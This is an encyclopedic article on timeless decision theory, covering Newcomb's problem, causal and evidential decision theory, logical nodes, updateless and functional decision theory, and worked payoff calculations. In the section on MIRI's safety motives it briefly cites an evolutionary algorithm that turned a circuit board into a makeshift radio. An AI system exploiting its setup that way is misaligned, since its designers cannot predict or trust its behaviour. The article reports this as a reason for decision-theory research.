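# Timeless Decision Theory

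## Newcomb's problem and the reasons for a third decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the computation it runs, everywhere that computation runs. A computation here is a procedure with all its inputs fixed, so that it has exactly one output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on AI safety, outlined TDT online in 2009 and described it at length in the paper *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

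Yudkowsky meant the theory to replace two older ones. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should take the act whose causal effects one expects to be best. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should take the act that would be the best news, given what it is evidence for. The two nearly always give the same answer in everyday choices, since an act is usually good news because it has good effects. They give different answers when something the agent cares about is correlated with the choice but not caused by it. Philosophers call such cases Newcomblike problems, after Newcomb's problem, which started the debate.

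### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor studied the agent and guessed which option the agent would choose. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box (one-boxers) and about people who take two.

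The story is fantastical, but in a review of the 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer mentions that realistic versions might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

An agent who follows EDT weighs each possible outcome *o* of an act *a* by how probable *o* is, given the news that the agent does *a*:

EDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P is probability, U(*o*) is how much the agent values the outcome (in this case, simply the dollars), and the sum runs over all the outcomes. With the 90% predictor:

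- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. It would do the same with a far less accurate predictor, since taking one box has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%.

CDT replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual. The expression *a* □→ *o* means "if the agent did *a*, *o* would result":

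CDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*a* □→ *o*) × U(*o*)

The predictor either filled the box or left it empty yesterday, and today's act can't change that, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same whichever act the agent considers. Taking one box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the CDT agent takes both. This is an instance of the dominance principle: an agent should take the option that is better in every possible state of the world, provided the choice can't influence which state obtains.

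Yet one-boxers receive $900,000 on average, and two-boxers receive $101,000. Philosophers call this objection to two-boxing "Why ain'cha rich?" Yudkowsky illustrates it by imagining evidential decision theorists on Caribbean vacations while causal decision theorists struggle to get tenure.

### Causal diagrams and interventions

A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In a diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's state of mind yesterday to both the prediction and today's choice. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the choice both have arrows to the payoff. Someone who sees the agent take one box learns something about yesterday's state of mind, and through it about the prediction and the box, because observing a variable gives evidence about its causes as well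 as its effects. (Someone who already knew that state of mind in full would learn nothing more about the prediction from the choice, because the common cause "screens off" its effects from each other.) An intervention removes the arrows into a variable, sets the variable to a value, and works out the effects downstream. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the rules for interventions, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses them to state CDT exactly. CDT removes the arrows into the agent's act, sets the act to each option in turn, and compares the payoffs. Once the arrow into the choice is gone, setting the choice has no bearing on what is in the box. EDT's formula treats the act as an observation and removes no arrows, so the choice remains evidence about the box's contents.

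### Complaints against both theories

EDT takes one box, but it also acts on correlations that have nothing to do with what the choice can achieve. For example, it can lead a person to give up purely beneficial chewing gum because carriers of a dangerous gene tend to chew it. Soares and Fallenstein, both MIRI researchers at the time, constructed another case called Evidential Blackmail. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has the program's source code and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message demanding $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The message explains all of this.

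Once the message has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is evidence that there is one. A $100 million loss is better news than a $150 million loss, so an EDT program pays, even though paying has no effect on the scandal. Over all cases, a program that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% without a scandal and $150 million in the rest. Its average loss is about $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a program that would refuse.

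Besides faulting CDT for losing the million, Yudkowsky observed in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) that cutting the choice off from its causes can produce bad forecasts. If half of all players take one box, the opaque box is full half the time. A CDT agent who uses that base rate expects $501,000 from taking both boxes, about five times what two-boxers actually get. A defender of CDT can easily reply that an agent who knows her own habits should set *p* at 10%. Her forecast is then correct, and she still takes both boxes.

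### Decision-determined problems and Gloria

The main argument of the 2010 paper begins with a distinction between two kinds of decision problem. In an action-determined problem, payoffs depend only on the acts an agent has performed. For example, a hot stove burns anyone who touches it, whatever sort of person they are. In a decision-determined problem, payoffs depend on the sort of choice the agent makes, which can matter even before the agent acts, as when a predictor fills boxes based on its prediction of that choice. CDT works well for action-determined problems, but Newcomb's problem is decision-determined.

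Yudkowsky limited the class to problems in which payoffs can depend on the type of decision but not on the exact algorithm behind it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor rewards one-boxing whether the agent chose it because of a theory, a superstition or a preference for opaque boxes. Without this limit, no theory could come out best, since one can always invent a benefactor who pays people for being causal decision theorists.

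Gloria is a hypothetical agent designed to do as well as possible on decision-determined problems. For each type of choice she could make, she works out what an agent who makes that type of choice receives, and she picks the best. Against the 90% predictor, she compares $900,000 with $101,000 and takes one box. Her figures match EDT's in this problem, but they can differ in others. In the chewing-gum problem, the gene doesn't depend on how anyone decides, so Gloria has no reason to give up gum.

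The paper also shows that a causal agent would want to be Gloria, which answers the worry that she is merely a character defined to win. Reena follows CDT, can rewrite her own decision procedure, and learns about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has examined her. Rewriting herself now would causally affect the prediction. If she becomes Gloria, the predictor will probably find a one-boxer and fill the box. By CDT's own formula, the rewrite is worth $900,000 and staying as she is is worth $101,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the rewrite. CDT therefore lacks what Yudkowsky calls reflective consistency on these problems. An agent is reflectively consistent on a class of problems if it would not wish to replace its own decision rule on them. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he treats the need for precommitments as a symptom of the same lack, and precommitments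 as a burdensome second-best.

Reena's solution depends on timing, though. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and the lone cooperator 0. Suppose a CDT agent is going to play against a perfect copy of itself. Before the copying, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the rewrite and the agent's payoff will rise from 1 to 2. After the copying, the same agent with the same preferences will not rewrite itself, because the copy is now a separate machine and CDT holds the copy's behaviour constant while varying the agent's own. The rewritten agent therefore copes with Newcomblike problems that begin after the rewrite but still does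 badly on those that began before it. Yudkowsky called the result "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT."

### Joyce's reply

The philosopher James Joyce answered the "Why ain'cha rich?" complaint in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and Yudkowsky quotes his answer at length. In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist offers people $1,000 in cash, having already deposited $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse. Rachel, who follows CDT, takes the cash, while Irene refuses it and is rich.

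Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich too. Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. She knew this, and knew that he knew it, so she had good reason to think that her account held no million. She took the $1,000 because it was the most she was going to get whatever she did. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were like her. Rachel says yes, it would have been better for her to be the refusing type. Irene thinks this settles the matter, but Rachel explains that wishing for Irene's options doesn't mean endorsing Irene's choice. Irene took $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000, while Rachel took $1,000 when her only alternative was nothing.

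Joyce also grants that the wish could give Rachel a reason to try to change her type before the psychologist makes his prediction. After that, it gives her no reason to do anything but take the money. So he doesn't disagree with Reena. It is consistent to hold that it is rational to become Gloria on Thursday, and that if someone hasn't, it is rational for them to take both boxes on Monday.

Yudkowsky bases his response on the idea of a decision-determined problem. The psychologist rewarded Irene for how she would choose, which a theory of choice is supposed to guide, and not for her genes or upbringing as such. The computer scientist Gary Drescher made a similar point in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He was addressing the claim that Newcomb's problem simply punishes rational people, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Unlike the pupil in that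 exam, the player in Newcomb's problem knows about the rigging and can take it into account.

Much of this dispute depends on which outcomes count as available to an agent. *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue about an agent whose causal reasoning repeatedly leads to her getting electric shocks, includes Joyce's type of defence among several. If every outcome open to her includes a shock, picking the milder one is no fault in her reasoning. Opponents can reply with a different notion of an available outcome. Comparing winnings can't settle which notion is right, because both sides agree on who ends up rich. The case of Gloria and Reena does raise some difficulty for causal decision theory, which has to recommend a rule that its own followers would pay to be rid of, given enough warning. Joyce accepts that consequence, while Yudkowsky thinks it disqualifies the theory.

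### Where the theory came from

Drescher was looking for a way between the two theories before Yudkowsky published his. Drescher's book *Good and Real* came out in May 2006, and Clark's review that July describes its central idea as a "subjunctive means-end relation", a link between an act and a state of affairs that the act does not cause but that would hold if one acted. Drescher illustrates this in his talk. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics either do or do not lead from the state of the world a billion years ago to his right hand being up now. If he wants that past state to be one that leads to his hand being up, he need only raise his hand. He doesn't change the past by doing so, but he has as much choice about whether it was such a state as about whether to raise his hand. In the same way, the player in Newcomb's problem has a choice about the state the predictor examined,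 and so about whether the million is in the box.

In 2009, a reviewer of *Good and Real* on the blog Bayesian Investor agreed with the one-box conclusion but could not see how the relation between the choice and the box's contents could be more than a correlation without being a form of causation. Drescher told his audience that he had no formal theory of the "would be if" relation. He described the book's approach as "a modified evidentialist theory" and said the work of Yudkowsky and others might be converging on something more rigorous.

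Yudkowsky explained his motives on 31 January 2008 in the post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He argued that rationalists should win, and that someone whose way of reasoning reliably loses should change it. He did not present the theory itself until August 2009, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had just posted his own decision theory, asked why he hadn't said sooner what his theory was about. Yudkowsky replied with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of parts from which a knowledgeable reader could reconstruct the theory. He estimated there that it handled 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature, and admitted that some problems remained open. The long paper followed in 2010.

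### Why MIRI counted this as safety work

The institute's reasons, according to Soares and Fallenstein, are that a highly capable system that decides badly at a critical moment could do enormous harm, and that tests can't cover situations its programmers never imagined. They cite an evolutionary algorithm set to design an oscillating circuit on real hardware. It turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They argue that trusting a system outside the test conditions requires a theory of why its way of deciding is good, which in turn requires an exact account of what the best decision is.

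Newcomblike problems are also less far-fetched for software than for people, because others can copy a program, read its source code and predict what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know how it works well enough to predict its move 90% of the time.

The thought experiment Retro Blackmail answers the suggestion that a capable agent would fix this problem by default because it has an incentive to improve its own reasoning. A researcher obtains an agent's original source code and has a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before the decision about the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. It should do so, because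 the researcher could foresee the rewrite from the original code and would not release the virus. A CDT agent declines. It reasons that the researcher's forecast comes from old code that its present act can't influence, so committing to refuse would only turn a $100 million loss into a $150 million one. On one way of drawing the causal diagram, the agent would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The case assumes a perfect predictor and is not evidence about any existing system.

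According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, MIRI launched a forum for research on agent foundations in 2014 and announced two more decision theory papers in 2017, one of them on TDT's successor, functional decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein favoured a remedy based on an idea that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had reached independently. The idea is to work out what would happen if an agent chose differently by changing the output of its decision algorithm, and therefore the behaviour of everything that runs the algorithm, instead of changing only the movement of a single machine.

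## Choosing the output of a shared computation, step by step

Like CDT, TDT compares interventions on a causal diagram, but it intervenes on the output of the agent's computation instead of the agent's physical act. Ordinary causal diagrams have no variable for that output. *Timeless Decision Theory* argues that they need one even when nobody is making a decision, starting with an example of two calculators.

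### Two calculators

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will both multiply 678 by 987 and display the result at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and knows they work, but hasn't done the multiplication. A reliable source has told the observer that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and the observer gives each a probability of 50%.

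In an ordinary causal diagram, the two displays are connected only through the machines' shared history, such as the factory that made them. The observer knows the exact state of each machine, which screens off that history. The displays are therefore independent in the diagram, which implies a 25% chance that Mongolia will show 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. Someone who believed this would pay up to $25 for a ticket that wins $100 in that event, even though the ticket is worthless.

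This problem doesn't arise with dice. Suppose a person in each place rolls a die and adds the result to the number in a sealed envelope, and both envelopes contain the same number. The sums are correlated, but an observer who knows that number and both rolls has no remaining uncertainty about either sum. With the calculators, the observer can know every physical fact and still not know the answer, because the observer hasn't done the arithmetic.

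Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a logical node, which stands for the unknown output of a computation and has an arrow to every physical process that runs it. Here the output is the product, and an arrow goes to each display. An observer who looks at one display now learns about the product, and so about the other display. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* extends the idea to three slightly unreliable calculators. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, the observer treats all three as evidence about the true product and probably sides with the two. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2023) gives a related reason for keeping a separate node for each display: one machine might have a faulty carry mechanism.

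The arrows from a logical node describe how uncertainty about arithmetic behaves. They don't mean that a number physically moves a machine, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that computations exist apart from the things that run them.

### The procedure and its formula

TDT also treats the agent's own decision as the unknown output of a computation. An ordinary intervention treats an act as if nothing in the diagram had influenced it, which is rarely true of people's choices. In Yudkowsky's example, a researcher testing whether wetting a pavement causes rain should toss a coin to decide when to pour the water, because otherwise she may well wait until the rain stops. When others can copy or predict an agent, the causes of its decision also matter because the same computation may be running somewhere else.

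The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the causal diagram of the problem.
2. Add a logical node for the output of the agent's own decision computation.
3. Draw arrows from this node to the agent's act and to every copy or prediction of the computation.
4. Set the node to each possible output in turn, and work out the expected utility of what follows.
5. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

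In 2009 Yudkowsky condensed this into a formula. In the notation used for CDT above, it is:

TDT: argmax over *a* of Σ P(this computation yields *a* □→ *o* | rest of the universe) × U(*o*)

As before, the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the value of an outcome, and □→ marks a counterfactual. "Argmax" means the formula returns the act *a* with the largest sum. P is the probability that *o* would follow if an intervention set the logical node to *a*. The upright bar means "given", and "rest of the universe" is what the agent knows about everything else, including the starting state of its own computation. That state screens off whatever produced it, such as the agent's upbringing.

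The important change from CDT is that "this computation yields *a*" replaces "the agent does *a*" to the left of the arrow. "This computation" is the one evaluating the formula. Yudkowsky would write the self-reference with a technique from Kurt Gödel's work in logic. The formula doesn't call itself forever, because the intervention hypothetically sets the output to *a* without running the computation again.

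### Newcomb's problem with a copyable player

Andy's mind runs on a computer, so others can copy it exactly. He arrives at 7 a.m., and the experimenters immediately copy him and his surroundings. They play the copy a recording saying that they have already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and watch what the copy chooses. If it takes only the opaque box, they put the million in Andy's opaque box. At 8 a.m. Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

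An observer who knew everything about Andy's state at 7 a.m. might still not know what he would choose, just as someone can inspect a calculator without knowing the product it will display. The diagram therefore has a logical node for Andy's decision. One arrow runs from it to his choice at 8 a.m., and another runs to the copy's choice, which determines what the experimenters put in the opaque box. If the node's value is "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill the opaque box, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If the value is "two boxes", the experimenters leave the opaque box empty and Andy gets $1,000, so a TDT agent in his place takes one box.

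CDT intervenes only on the choice at 8 a.m., so it compares worlds in which Andy's choice varies and the copy's stays the same. Yudkowsky objects that this is like imagining that 678 × 987 has one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune. TDT also has to imagine impossible things, because it needs a logical counterfactual for every option the agent ends up rejecting. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a computation gave an output that it doesn't give. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that a TDT agent doesn't know which of these worlds are impossible until it has decided, whereas the CDT agent can already see the contradiction.

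Yudkowsky also accuses causal theorists of treating their own choices as an exception. Bob, a follower of CDT, watches a thousand games and correctly expects a full box whenever a player takes only one. When his own turn comes, he switches to a diagram in which his choice has no connection with the box's contents. Yudkowsky has Bob reply that the proper test is for an outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the "one box" button for him. Bob would then get nothing, as CDT implies. Yudkowsky acknowledges that experiment can't settle which test is right, because the dispute is over the consequences of decisions that nobody makes.

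A predictor can work out Andy's choice without running an exact copy of his computation. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Carl Gauss is supposed to have found that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. Similarly, a predictor could leave out details that don't affect Andy's choice, such as the colour of the walls. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy, one logical node can represent both.

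For a predictor that is only probably right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's logical node to an ordinary node for the prediction and attaches a probability of error. With the 90% predictor, the expected payoffs are the same as Gloria's, so TDT again takes one box. The arrow points this way because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, while changing the prediction would not change Andy. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal diagrams are the wrong tool for uncertain relations between mathematical facts.

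### Chewing gum

So far TDT has agreed with EDT. The two part ways over chewing gum, a form of the problem that philosophers usually call the smoking lesion. A gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection. The paper lists these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
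| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both rows. To work out what each theory recommends, we also need to know how common the gene is, which the paper doesn't include. Its overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for non-chewers contradict the table, because at most 89% of chewers can die and at least 11% of non-chewers must, however many carry the gene. We instead assume that half the population has the gene, and that carriers make up 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers.

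EDT treats the choice as evidence about the gene, so its risks of death are:

- Chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- Don't chew: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

An EDT agent therefore avoids gum. In TDT's diagram no arrow runs from the agent's computation to the gene, so the chance of having the gene stays at 50% whatever the output:

- Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%
- Don't chew: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

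A TDT agent chews the gum, as a CDT agent would. The assumed 50% frequency of the gene doesn't affect the choice, because chewing gum lowers the risk by 3 to 10 percentage points however common the gene is.

EDT's well-known answer to the chewing gum problem is the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. An agent who notices an urge to chew gum already has evidence of carrying the gene. Chewing adds no further evidence, so EDT can recommend it. Yudkowsky's EDT agents lack this insight into their own urges. He adds that Eells thought a more elaborate version of the defence would lead EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so that version would not help an agent who wants both to chew gum and to win the million.

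The paper's diagram for this problem makes the strong assumption that everyone without the gene follows EDT and avoids gum, while all carriers share a different decision algorithm that outputs "chew". The gene determines which algorithm a person has but can't change what either algorithm returns. Suppose a carrier, Louie, thinks, "If only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene." He is imagining that his own decision changes while every other carrier, with the same algorithm, keeps chewing. If the shared output were "avoid gum", nobody would chew. Avoiding gum would then no longer be evidence of lacking the gene, and 99% of carriers would die instead of 89%.

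This assumption makes Louie's mistake look just like the CDT agent's mistake about Andy. The recommendation to chew doesn't depend on the assumption, because the gene comes before the decision whether or not carriers share an algorithm.

Yudkowsky devised Newcomb's Soda to distinguish TDT from a theory that merely gives EDT's answer when a million dollars is at stake and CDT's answer otherwise. Nozick once proposed a weighted mixture of EDT and CDT that would behave in much that way. In Newcomb's Soda, volunteers drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour in the past, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

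EDT picks chocolate because its figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with chocolate in place of taking one box. A mixture that takes one box would also pick chocolate. TDT picks vanilla because the decision has no influence on which soda the volunteer drank. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. All four chose vanilla, and three of them took one box while the fourth took both. This shows that some people find TDT's pair of answers natural, though four friends are too few to tell how common that is.

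### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the third example, two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players are exact twins, the same computation produces both moves, so a TDT agent compares only two cases. Setting the shared node to "cooperate" gives 5 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates. A CDT agent defects because it holds the twin's move fixed.

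Most opponents are not certain to be twins. Let *p* be the probability that the other player runs the same computation. Otherwise the other player's move is independent of the agent's, with some probability *q* of cooperation. The expected payoffs are:

- Cooperate: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) × 5*q*
- Defect: *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 + 5*q*)

Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 4 against a twin and loses 1 against an independent player. The loss is the same whatever the independent player does, so *q* does not affect the choice. The expected gain from cooperating is 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1, so a TDT agent cooperates when *p* is greater than 1/5. With other payoffs the threshold would be different.

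As Altair notes, a TDT agent will defect if it knows its partner will cooperate no matter what, so this cooperation does not come from kindness.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation between similar reasoners in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), under the name "superrationality". Superrational players assume that others like them will reach the same conclusion, so each chooses the move that is best if all of them choose it. Altair says this idea inspired TDT, and Yudkowsky's abstract presents TDT as a formal version of it. The calculation above assigns a probability to the similarity that superrational players assume, and a TDT agent defects when that probability is too low.

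### Wei Dai's counterexample

In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described a game that "TDT clearly loses and CDT clearly wins". A contestant submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, against programs supplied by Omega, an all-knowing being that appears in many such puzzles. Omega's programs follow TDT and have access to the source code of the contestant's program. Each of them is equally likely to face another TDT program or the contestant's.

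Suppose the contestant submits a CDT program, which will defect. If one of Omega's programs cooperates, any TDT opponent will cooperate too, so the Omega program's expected payoff is half of 5 plus half of 0, or 2.5. If it defects, every opponent will also defect, and it will get 1. Omega's programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6. If the contestant submits a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and it gets 5.

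Even a contestant who follows TDT should therefore submit a CDT program. Dai also argued that a TDT agent playing in person would rewrite itself to defect if it could modify itself and Omega's programs could not. If so, TDT fails Yudkowsky's own test of reflective consistency in this game.

Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed reflective consistency only for decision-determined problems, and that this game is not one. Omega's programs respond to how the submitted program's move depends on their own, so two algorithms can face different payoffs for the same move. He also asked what would happen if the TDT programs defected against every CDT program to discourage people from submitting one. That raises the question of which side commits first, which he considered an open problem for the theory.

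The reply is fair to the original claim, but it concedes an important case. Dai's game is a contest between programs that can read one another's source code, and such programs were among MIRI's reasons for thinking that Newcomblike problems would matter for AI.

### An unfinished paper

The 2010 paper never sets out TDT as a formal algorithm. Near the end, Yudkowsky gives the procedure in words and says he will "delay the formal presentation" because he wants to add some steps. These relate to a proposal by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that a choice should still look best to an agent who has just learned that they will make it. Yudkowsky says that working through a Newcomblike problem will show why the extra steps are necessary. The next and last section is about free will and determinism, and the paper never works through the problem.

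A review of the prisoner's dilemma is missing as well. Both the short and the long abstract say that TDT leads to mutual cooperation in a single round, and the long one says that the paper will review the game. Sections 6 to 10 instead discuss how an agent might correct its own intuitions, why readers should be open to a new theory, and how causal diagrams work. The body of the paper mentions the prisoner's dilemma only once, in section 2, to say that a different game is unlike it.

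Altair, then a research fellow at MIRI, supplied the missing analysis in a paper the institute published on its website in 2013. In it, EDT, CDT and TDT use the same expected-utility formula and differ only in what they do to the causal diagram before applying it. TDT adds logical nodes to the diagram, treats the node for its own output as the decision, and then proceeds as CDT would.

Altair draws the prisoner's dilemma with one node for TDT's output and another for whatever else the opponent might be running. The opponent's move depends on both. TDT cooperates if the opponent is very likely to make the same move, and defects if the two moves are unrelated. Altair leaves the payoffs as symbols, so this result has no numerical threshold like 1/5. According to Altair, Spohn's similar 2003 theory, unlike TDT, did not reach mutual cooperation in a single round.

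A programmer still could not simply run Altair's version, because the agent must be given a causal diagram and needs some way to recognise which parts of the world are running its own computation. Altair concedes that deciding where to put the logical nodes and what probabilities to give them is "not yet an algorithmic process".

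## Choosing after an observation, and the later theories UDT and FDT

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what is in the opaque box. In other problems, it first learns something important, such as how a coin landed. The usual advice is to update one's probabilities on this information and then use them to calculate expected utility. Agents that update get worse results in some problems with predictors, and TDT's successors choose without updating.

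### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is selfish and extremely good at reading faces. He offers a lift to town in return for $100 from a cash machine on arrival. Nothing can force the hitchhiker to pay once they get there, so the driver will help only if he can see that the hitchhiker will pay. Yudkowsky used these figures in 2009.

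A CDT agent who has reached town doesn't pay, because it gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, since it already knows it is safe and learning that it was $100 poorer would be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves both in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) cites a 2014 analysis by Hintze for this verdict.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky listed the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. The agent's logical node has one arrow to the agent's action in town and another to the driver's forecast. Setting the node to "refuse" leaves the agent in the desert, and setting it to "pay" costs $100, so the agent pays.

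But the agent does this calculation in town, when it already knows that the driver rescued it. TDT's formula weighs outcomes given "the rest of the universe", and it isn't obvious whether that includes the rescue. If the agent treats the rescue as an effect of its own computation, it works out for each output whether the driver would have rescued it, finds that a refuser would still be in the desert, and pays. If it holds the rescue fixed, refusing saves $100. With an infallible driver, this second calculation isn't well defined, because it combines a refusal with a rescue that could not have happened. If the driver errs even once in a billion cases, the calculation is well defined and favours refusing. The old wiki entry on TDT at LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate took place, counts the hitchhiker problem as a success for the theory, which requires the first reading.

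### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the same forum, published a harder case in 2009. In Yudkowsky's version, Omega, who is honest and predicts people accurately, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $1,000. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has come up heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

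Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. After heads, paying just loses $1,000.

A TDT agent refuses to pay because of the fourth step of its procedure, where it sets its logical node to each possible output and works out what follows. By then the agent knows that the coin came up heads. No arrow runs from its computation to the coin, so heads stays fixed whichever output it considers, on either reading of "the rest of the universe". An arrow does run to Omega's prediction, but the prediction affects the payoff only on tails. Setting the node to "pay" therefore yields −$1,000, and "refuse" yields $0. This differs from the hitchhiker's case, where the rescue depended on his computation.

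Yudkowsky thought the agent should pay, since an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. By his own standard, then, TDT is not reflectively consistent in this case. He admitted in 2009 that he had no general theory that gave the right answer. He wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know how the coin had fallen, but he had no formal account of how an agent that knows one thing should choose as if it knew another. That August he wrote that Nesov and Wei Dai might have solved the problem.

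### Updateless decision theory

Dai's solution is updateless decision theory (UDT), which he set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data. It also has descriptions of the ways the world might be, written as programs, some of which run S as a part. It decides like this:

1. Take a possible output Y.
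2. Work out how each world-program would run if S returned Y whenever it received X.
3. Average the value of the results, using the probabilities the agent started with.
4. Repeat for every other output, and return the best.

The agent never discards the worlds that its observations rule out. The input X matters only because it identifies where in the world-programs the choice has an effect. Worlds that the choice can't affect add the same amount to every option, so they don't change which option is best.

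Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and stands to lose it on heads or gain $10,000 on tails. If S returns "give" on seeing heads, the agent ends with nothing on heads and, if Omega predicts accurately, $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with $100 either way. So S gives up the money even though it has seen heads. Omega needn't be very accurate, because paying is better as long as it makes Omega more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment.

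Dai's second example shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. The agent must give the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white will be red, and it is scored for accuracy. It starts with 5/10, and after one red ball it answers 4/9, just as an updating agent would. It chooses that answer because, as a reply to the input "one red so far", it scores best over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

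Dai corrected a flaw in the procedure in February 2010. The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses an act for the input it has received, while UDT 1.1 chooses a plan with an act for every possible input, and then carries out the act for the input it receives. Suppose Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must press button A or button B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they press different buttons and nothing if they press the same one.

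Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 looks for the best output on the input "1". If it has no idea what the program returns on "2", both buttons look equally good, and copy 2 is in the same position. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both press A and get nothing. Under UDT 1.1, each copy compares four plans. The plans "1 presses A, 2 presses B" and the reverse both win. Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same winning plan and each presses its assigned button.

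### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the family its best-known statement in 2017. In functional decision theory (FDT), a decision is the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the agent picks the output that would have the best results. Their formula is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* gives the agent's probabilities, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed. *V* is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, and "do" marks an intervention. The "FDT" inside the brackets is a logical node in the graph that represents this same function's output on these inputs.

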